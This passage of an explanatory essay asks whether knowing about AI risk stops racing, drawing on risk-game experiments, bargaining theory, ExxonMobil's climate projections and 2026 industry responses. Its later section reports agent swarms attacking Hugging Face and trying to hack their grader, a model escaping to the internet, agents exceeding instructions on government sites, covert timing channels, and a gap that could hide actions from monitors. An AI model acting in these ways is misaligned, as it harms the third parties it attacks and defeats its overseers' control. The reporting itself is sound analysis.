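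The risk in this game also fell on each player alone, so the experiment tests whether people will accept a known danger to themselves in order to win, not whether they will endanger everyone. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%, which modestly supports the view that knowing the risk is not sufficient for safety when people endanger only themselves.

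### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave this game to language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Some models reacted to the risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when it was high.

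Adding a sentence to the instructions about how willing the company's executive was to take risks could matter even more. Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, between the most cautious description and the boldest. Human players' taste for risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

These results are very weak evidence about how the people who run AI companies would behave. The choices varied by model and with how the researchers described the model's role, and the average behavior of several chatbots is a poor guide to any executive's. The results would be more relevant if companies let AI agents make such decisions, because two agents with the same information about a risk might respond to it in opposite ways.

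It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, since a model can evidently make plausible moves in a game it cannot follow. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven they compared with people. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs.

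### Reaching a target together

In other experiments, the whole group suffers if it fails. The best known is from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Each group had six people with €40 each, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later paper that repeated part of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money, and they knew this chance from the start.

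At 90%, about half of the groups reached the target. At 50% almost every group failed, and at 10% all of them did.

The payoffs explain much of this. A fair share of the target is €20 per person, which leaves each player with €20. When the chance of loss is 10%, a player in a group that gives nothing expects to keep €36, so even the group as a whole does better on average by not contributing. At 50%, the expected amount falls to €20, the same as after paying a fair share. At 90%, it is only €4, so everyone is much better off if the group reaches the target.

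But a player in the 90% version who expects the others to give too little should still keep the money, because a contribution to a failed fund is wasted. The game is therefore a stag hunt, like the worked game about two developers. About half the groups failed, although every member would have gained from success.

The size of the known risk made a large difference here, which supports the case for better epistemics. If a group believed the risk was 10% when it was really 90%, correcting the mistake could raise its chance of success from almost zero to about one half. But the group would still need something else to raise it much further.

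### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that one kind of knowledge nearly guaranteed that a group would avoid a shared loss. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost about €15.

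Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had contributed. In some groups, the size of the loss was uncertain too.

| Chips needed | Loss per person | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
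| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss 18 times out of 20, while groups that did not know the threshold failed all 20 times. In 16 of those failures, the group contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss.

The reason is that a known threshold makes each contribution decisive. Suppose nine students contribute 15 chips each and the tenth is deciding whether to do the same. Contributing 15 chips costs her €6, gets her €0.75 back, and prevents her from losing €15. If she holds back one chip, she saves less than €1 but loses the €15. So she contributes if she trusts the others to do the same, which makes the game a stag hunt.

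When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, no single chip is decisive. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to every member. With the usual €0.05 added, the student who buys the chip gains €0.20, but by then she usually has to pay €1 for it. The group as a whole gains €2 from each chip, so it would do best to buy all 200. Each student, however, does better by letting someone else pay, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

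The students in these groups understood the danger. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked them to estimate the threshold and the loss, their average answers were close to the true expected values. Better forecasts of the odds would not have helped them, because they needed to know where the threshold was, and nobody in the game could find that out in advance.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation. This may be because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above each student's net cost of contributing a fair share, €5.25. The result might have been different if the range had included trivial losses.

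But a group may not need to know the threshold exactly. If the students knew it to within a range of 15 chips, each chip in that range would cut the chance of disaster by one fifteenth. That reduction is worth €1 to the student who buys the chip, so with the usual €0.05, a €1 chip would return €1.05. With a range of 20 chips, it would return only €0.80. Better knowledge might therefore have little effect for a long time. On these payoffs, research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would leave the dilemma in place, and a little more research could then remove it.

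Other research has also broadly found that unknown thresholds reduce cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 paper, adds that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. When people don't even know how likely each possible threshold is, some experiments found that cooperation falls further and others found no significant effect, according to a short discussion of earlier research in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a 2024 paper about a game called Port of Mars.

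Barrett and Dannenberg think that uncertainty about climate thresholds mostly can't be reduced, and they recommend changing the payoffs instead. For example, countries can restrict trade with those that stay out of a treaty, as they did to protect the ozone layer. These results give a strong reason to try to locate a comparable threshold for AI, though they don't show whether anyone could.

### Knowing what the others know

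In a stag hunt, each player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. The students in the chip game could communicate about this in a limited way before contributing. Each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge of a number of chips, and the whole group saw every proposal and pledge.

When the threshold was known and the loss was fixed, 98% of students contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged. These students pledged about 158 chips per group, roughly twice what they gave. Both sets of students had the same chance to make their intentions common knowledge, but this helped only the students who had a reason to keep their pledges.

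Even when a group knew the threshold, one person could make it fail. In each of the two such groups that failed, a single student contributed far less than pledged. An agreement among ten AI developers could be just as fragile if safety required all of them to take part.

Communication may also help by keeping up morale. In the collective-risk game in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players kept cooperating for longer when their group had fallen behind its target. Communication did not sway committed free riders, which suggests it works mainly on people already willing to help.

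A public event can create common knowledge, as the meeting did for the tenants of the cold building. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people keep track of a few layers of who knows what and infer the rest when an event is public.

In two studies, participants inferred from a public event that everyone knew about it, that everyone knew that everyone knew, and so on without limit. They also made mistakes, sometimes taking the inference too far or confusing who knew what. De Freitas and colleagues think that this mixture helps explain both large-scale cooperation and failures such as bank runs, in which people rush to withdraw their money because they expect everyone else to do so. A public warning about AI could therefore help developers stop together, but a public sign that one of them has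 sped up could convince all the others that they are in a race.

### From students to firms and states

The small stakes in these games could bias the results in either direction. Participants in the race could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work, and many people who would gamble with £2 would never gamble with their lives. But the head of an AI company may have billions of dollars and a life's work at stake in the real race, which makes it harder to stop.

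The players were also anonymous and equal, and each decided only on their own behalf. A company has a board, investors, employees and a reputation, and it may face a regulator. A government can watch its rivals for years and punish them for breaking a promise, which may make cooperation easier than in a one-off game. It also has to satisfy voters or generals who may want different things. The 56% rate of Unsafe play and the 18 successes out of 20 are therefore not reliable estimates of what such organisations would do.

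The differences between versions of a game are more informative, because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest constant. Knowing the threshold had a very large effect, and that effect follows from simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic would apply to a company or state that cared mainly about its own payoff. For both reasons, the effect is more likely to carry over than the finding about rivals' moves, which came from an exploratory analysis of one experiment.

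International climate policy gives the threshold result some support outside the laboratory. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, countries endorsed limiting global warming to 2°C, but their voluntary pledges were far too small to meet that limit. The students who faced an uncertain threshold likewise pledged less than the targets they proposed. But Barrett and Dannenberg already knew about Copenhagen and designed their game with the climate in mind, so the similarity is not an independent test of their result.

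In the formal models, an AI race is so dangerous because it combines a prize for the winner with a disaster that everyone shares. None of these experiments has both. The race experiment had a prize, but players risked only their own earnings, while the collective-risk games had a shared disaster but no prize for getting ahead. A closer test would let one player's Unsafe choices wipe out both players' earnings and vary how much each player knew about that danger.

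## What remains when people agree on the facts but not on what they want?

The players in the laboratory games all wanted more money, but governments, companies and voters want different things and can clash over AI even if they agree on how dangerous it is. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in war, which sometimes breaks out even though both sides know it will harm them.

### Why states fail to strike a bargain

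In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why two rational states would ever fight. Suppose they are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist in most disputes, because fighting wastes something the two sides could have shared. An explanation of a war therefore has to include why the states didn't agree on such a split, and Fearon considers three possible reasons.

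Private information is one reason states can fail to reach a deal. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each is certain it would win a war that costs the winner $20. Each then expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both of them that much. Accurate beliefs would solve this problem, since two states that both know the odds are even would prefer many possible splits to war. But each state gets a better deal if it looks stronger than it is, so neither can take the other's word. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia underrated Japan's army. Japan could not correct the mistake by praising its own forces, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

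In a simple bargaining model, Fearon shows that letting a state talk about its willingness to fight does not change the risk of war. The information has to come from a source the other side can trust, or from an action a bluffing state would be unwilling to take. Better epistemics can therefore help with this cause of conflict only if they make claims more credible.

Indivisible stakes are another possible cause of conflict. Two princes cannot both sit on the same throne, and two states may think they cannot share control of the first superintelligent system. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. If two states tossed a coin for control of superintelligence, the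 loser would need some reason to accept the result.

Commitment problems are the cause of conflict that better information does least to resolve. In Fearon's model, the states have no secrets from each other and fully understand each other's motives, but they still cannot rely on a deal because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it.

### Two states that both fear AI

Suppose states A and B both know that racing to build advanced AI carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves them with nothing. The benefits of AI are worth 100 in the first year and a total of 900 in later years. If the states race now and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning all 1,000, so each expects 80% of 500, or 400. If they develop AI slowly together, they avoid the disaster and can have 500 each.

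But A is building chip factories faster than B, and both know that A would have a 90% chance of winning a race that started next year. By then, racing would be worth only 72 to B (80% of 10% of 900). A could therefore demand almost all of the remaining benefits, and B would have to accept.

B can foresee this and might ask for its share in advance, but A can give it at most 100 in the first year. B can therefore count on at most 172 if it agrees to go slowly.

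| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both race now | 400 | 400 |
| Both go slowly and keep to an even split | 500 | 500 |
| Both go slowly, A gives B the whole first year, then A uses its new strength | 828 | 172 |

So B races now, A has to race too, and both run a 20% risk that they understood and wanted to avoid. A also loses from a race, so it would have liked to promise an even split. But A could get far more next year by breaking that promise, and B knows it. This can happen even if neither state is especially greedy or suspicious. Fearon makes the same point about preventive wars, in which the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

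Whether B races depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If A's chance of winning rose only from 50% to 55%, B could safely agree to go slowly. The 'severity of a disaster also matters. With the shift to 90%, B races unless the chance of disaster is above about 76%. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead of being left with nothing, that threshold falls to about 27%. Learning that AI is more dangerous than they thought could therefore still stop the two states from racing, but the danger might have to be very high.

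A could also solve the problem by giving up some of its growing advantage. Fearon gives the example of the old European balance of power, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack. A might share its new chips with B or put them under joint control. Inspectors counting the chips would not be enough by themselves, because B already knows how many A will have. B needs a way to stop A from using them against it.

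Handing over chips could create a new commitment problem, because they would make B stronger in the next negotiation. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Deals are also fragile when striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeated encounters do not make them safer, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate. The same could be true of AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can cooperate because each would respond if the other sped up, but that threat would not deter them if the first side to build superintelligence could immediately disable its rivals.

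*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's framework to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the lead-up to advanced AI. Fearon is fairly cautious about how often such problems cause wars by themselves. For example, he thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army in 1914 made them more willing to risk a war but did not produce the war on its own.

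He is also optimistic about stag hunts. He finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem, because they could simply talk. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, a shared understanding of the danger and a few serious summits might help a lot. If power is shifting quickly between the two states, talking will probably achieve much less.

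### Mistake theory and conflict theory

Fearon's states want the same prize and would rather not fight for it, but in some disagreements about AI the sides want different things. Political writers sometimes distinguish between mistake theory and conflict theory. According to mistake theory, political problems come mainly from errors, so better information and institutions can solve them. According to conflict theory, they come mainly from groups that want incompatible things and know it. If a factory pollutes a river, a mistake theorist might commission a study of the water, while a conflict theorist would ask who owns the factory and who lives downstream.

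The case for better societal epistemics relies heavily on mistake theory. The supporter of epistemic tools who noted that some people profit from AI risks that others bear thinks this picture of the race is largely right but overlooks other people too. Some would accept a high risk to everyone for a chance to save themselves or their families from death. Some would rather see humanity annihilated than an enemy country win. All these people may understand the danger perfectly well, and they will notice and resist attempts to work around them.

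An AI race can happen even if nobody wants an AI takeover, as long as some people are willing to risk one. People who want to live forever or get rich, for example, accept some chance of a takeover in return for what they want. Finnveden is probably right that very few powerful people want a takeover, but that doesn't rule out a race.

Even people who prefer annihilation to defeat may be open to a bargain. Suppose a state values its own victory at 100, its enemy's victory at 0 and annihilation at 30. If an evenly matched race has a 20% chance of annihilating everyone, the race is worth 46 to that state (80% of 50, plus 20% of 30). The state will never concede, because conceding is worth 0. However, it would prefer an even split, worth 50, to the race if both sides had to keep to the split. If it learned that the risk was 60%, the race would be worth only 38, and it might accept a smaller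 share.

The situation is much worse if the state values annihilation at more than 50. Racing then beats an even split at every level of risk, and learning that the race is more dangerous makes racing more attractive. Such preferences are probably rare among national leaders. Fearon assumes that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, and mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

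Many partisans are less extreme than they sound. If they act out of fear of the other side or loyalty to their own, a settlement that makes them feel secure may satisfy them. But the rules of a negotiation are rarely neutral, since they determine who takes part and what counts as a fair division. People who expect to lose under those rules have good reason to oppose them, however well everyone understands AI.

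### Who should want AI sooner?

Age and health give people different reasons to hurry, even when they agree on the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence, if it goes well, could cut their death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

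Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. This calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it does not show that anyone should accept a 97% risk when they could wait for a safer system.

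People who agree on the risks of AI can still disagree about when to launch it, because a delay can help some of them and harm others. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk that the AI kills everyone from 30% to 10%. A healthy young woman with a 95% chance of living another ten years has a 70% chance of surviving the launch if it happens now and about an 86% chance if it is delayed. Her great-grandfather, who has a 30% chance of living that long, has a 70% chance if it happens now and a 27% chance if it is delayed.

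Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier AI launch. In most of his models, the best delay is at most a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He often finds it best to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

These claims are about what would serve people's interests, which may differ from what they actually prefer. Bostrom notes that an old man may care more about his grandchildren than about his own chances. But young people may also care about their parents and grandparents, and he suggests that the two effects may roughly cancel out. Many people also don't value extra years in proportion to their number, and few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately.

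Olle Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain than most people from an early launch of superintelligence, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics objected that ordinary people care about their children and the survival of the world. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but that it may form part of a more plausible view. The paper is therefore a poor guide to what society should do, and is more useful as a description of what a well-informed person might want if they cared mainly about their own survival.

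Differing goals could make safety research less helpful than it looks. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, someone who followed Bostrom's simplest calculation would refuse to launch a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone, but would launch it if a new safety technique cut that chance to 90%.

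A bargain may be possible here too. If ordinary medicine greatly slowed ageing, old people would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year delay would then carry no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does today. Governments could win over some impatient people by investing heavily in medical research while they slow the most dangerous AI. Others would still be impatient for the wealth and pleasures that superintelligence might bring.

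### What ExxonMobil knew

ExxonMobil is a useful test of mistake theory because its own scientists were right about global warming while its leaders publicly cast doubt on the science. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists. Twelve documents, dated between 1977 and 2003, contained 16 projections of global temperature. The company's scientists produced 12 of these projections with models they had built or run, usually with outside researchers, and took the other four from other sources.

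Depending on the measure, between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government models. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than predicting no change. The projections' average score was 67% for temperature over time. By the same measure, the three projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

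ExxonMobil's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age, and correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. But in 2000, chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013, his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

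The company disputes this account. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" reach the wrong conclusions, and that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. According to Fortune (2023), he also said its research had led to more than 150 papers, including 50 peer-reviewed publications. Michigan Public (2023) reported that he accused critics of recasting well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. His statement came before the study was published and did not address its specific findings.

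Part of this reply is fair. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, so the company did not keep all of its climate research secret. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, but their study uses established methods to compare the projections with the temperature record. If ExxonMobil's scientists kept pace with their field, the company had access to good information about climate change. Its leaders still told the public that the science was too uncertain.

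It is harder to know what those leaders believed. A 1982 briefing with an accurate projection circulated widely among Exxon's managers, but that does not show what Raymond thought 18 years later. He may have known that the projections were sound and misled the public, as a conflict theorist would suspect, or he may have persuaded himself that they were unreliable because accepting them would have been so bad for business. In either case, accurate research inside the company was not enough to make its public statements accurate. One company cannot show how often this happens, and researchers chose to study ExxonMobil partly because of its record of challenging climate science.

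### People who know their own interests

The ExxonMobil case also suggests that better information can help people resist a powerful actor even when it does not change that actor's mind. If voters had seen the company's internal projections in the 1980s, its later expressions of doubt might have persuaded fewer of them.

*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short forum post, applies this idea to political power. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, a leader who wanted to rule against most people's interests would struggle to win a majority in a referendum or a legislature. Courts and legislatures would also be more likely to resist, because they respond to public opinion. For example, if voters could see that a better-funded Congress would serve them, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding. The post also cites research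 that treats coups as coordination games, in which control of information is crucial because each potential supporter tries to guess what the others will do.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks information is useless when people want different things. But the post, written in half an hour, deliberately makes only the favourable case. It concedes that an executive could become so powerful that public opposition no longer mattered, or could work with powerful private companies against the public interest. The public might foresee such a threat and organise against it, but that requires coordination as well as understanding.

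Better information can help the powerful too. A government that understands its citizens very well may find it easier to divide them, and a small group with the best AI tools may be able to organise in secret before the public can respond. Even a public that understands its interests perfectly will sometimes want an AI race. If most voters in a country believe that winning would make them rich and that foreigners would bear much of the risk, a government that slows down will be acting against the voters' wishes.

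## What have AI developers and governments done since they acknowledged the risk?

Several AI industry leaders worried about AI before they started building it, so the industry is a useful test of whether people who know about a danger avoid it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, partly because they feared what advanced AI could do. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

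All three companies kept building more powerful systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he thought this made sense because the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can make the world safer by giving its rivals reasons to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

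Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company has the most influence when it leads, but leading also speeds up everyone else. A magazine profile saved on the reading service Readwise describes Anthropic in early 2025, days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Amodei had in effect promised to slow down when necessary, but his company was racing to keep up with its competitors and closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

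### A change of mind

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity would soon receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He did not propose slowing down. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi read the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. A month later, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models need.

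By September, Amodei had changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

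Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

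If this account of his reasoning is accurate, he changed his estimate of the danger and also came to think that a delay would achieve more. Someone can therefore take a risk very seriously and still refuse to slow down because they see no good use for the extra time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills in AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

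In Amodei's summary, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that less severe incidents had happened across the industry. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

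In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The second pause followed a new escape. On 20 September, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), it announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys that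 gave access to Department of Education data, but they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Around the same time, it shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

Training restarted on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the live internet during training and gives them saved copies of web pages instead. It also told teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws. In one experiment, agents on separate systems exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

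This substantially changed how OpenAI trains its models, but outsiders could not confirm that it was enough. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

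### The call to slow down

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. First, frontier developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access like an employee's, to check that they keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need help from governments, because some forms of coordination may be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

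Altman agreed the industry should slow its pace and said OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also expressed support.

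The promise about evaluators has proved hard to keep in full. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's review of Amodei's essay, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says that evaluators do not get access to everything an employee could see. Even companies that have done nothing wrong have reason to withhold some information, because they have trade secrets to protect.

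On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

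The delay slowed only part of Anthropic's work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. But Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and similar work, and began moving more than 100 other employees. It probably would not have needed to reassign so many people if it wanted only good publicity.

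Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing this wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

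Fourteen days is short, but the legal version could matter a lot. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every six months, and each model helps build the next. A 14-day wait would take up about 8% of that cycle, and a 60- to 90-day wait between a third and a half. Progress would slow by less than this, because people could keep working with help from older models.

Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to show good enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the system.

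OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of ten, and better models score lower. Perplexity may not reflect abilities that a model gains from later training or better tools, which is presumably why OpenAI would combine it with other tests. The company also promised to publish its own scores over time, even though they could help its competitors.

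NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, two firms can keep development in step with safety because each can see what the other is doing, but by OpenAI's account the real companies often can't. Evaluators inside each company and published measures of progress would supply some of that information. Better epistemics could help here, but the companies need knowledge of each other's conduct rather than more evidence that AI is dangerous.

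### What governments did

President Trump rejected a slowdown after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September. He said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. Condon reports that Trump thinks the fears about AI are overblown.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it because it recommended steps like his embedded evaluators. But he argues in the same essay that voluntary promises are not enough and that only legislation can make sure every company complies.

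At the September meeting, the United States and China set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent also said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

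None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China threatened to retaliate. The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

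On the same day, Trump said in a speech to leaders of Asian and Pacific countries that the United States would not allow any global regulation that might restrain superintelligence. He acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" that called for great care, according to the translated remarks in Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

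Trump's refusal is weaker evidence against the value of better epistemics than it may seem. If he really thinks the danger is small, he is not someone who understands the danger and races anyway. He may be the kind of powerful person Finnveden worries about, one who underestimates the risk. But someone willing to take almost any risk to beat China would also have a reason to call the fears overblown, and Trump's public remarks fit either explanation.

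China's response looks more like distrust. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. This suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wants the United States to maintain its export controls on AI technology, and he says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A Chinese official could agree with him about the danger and still think that a slowdown on those terms would make China lose the AI race.

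### Did the companies race anyway?

Companies that knew about the risk took several steps to address it. These steps slowed them down, and most did not depend on what anyone else did.

| Step | Who took it | How long it lasts | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
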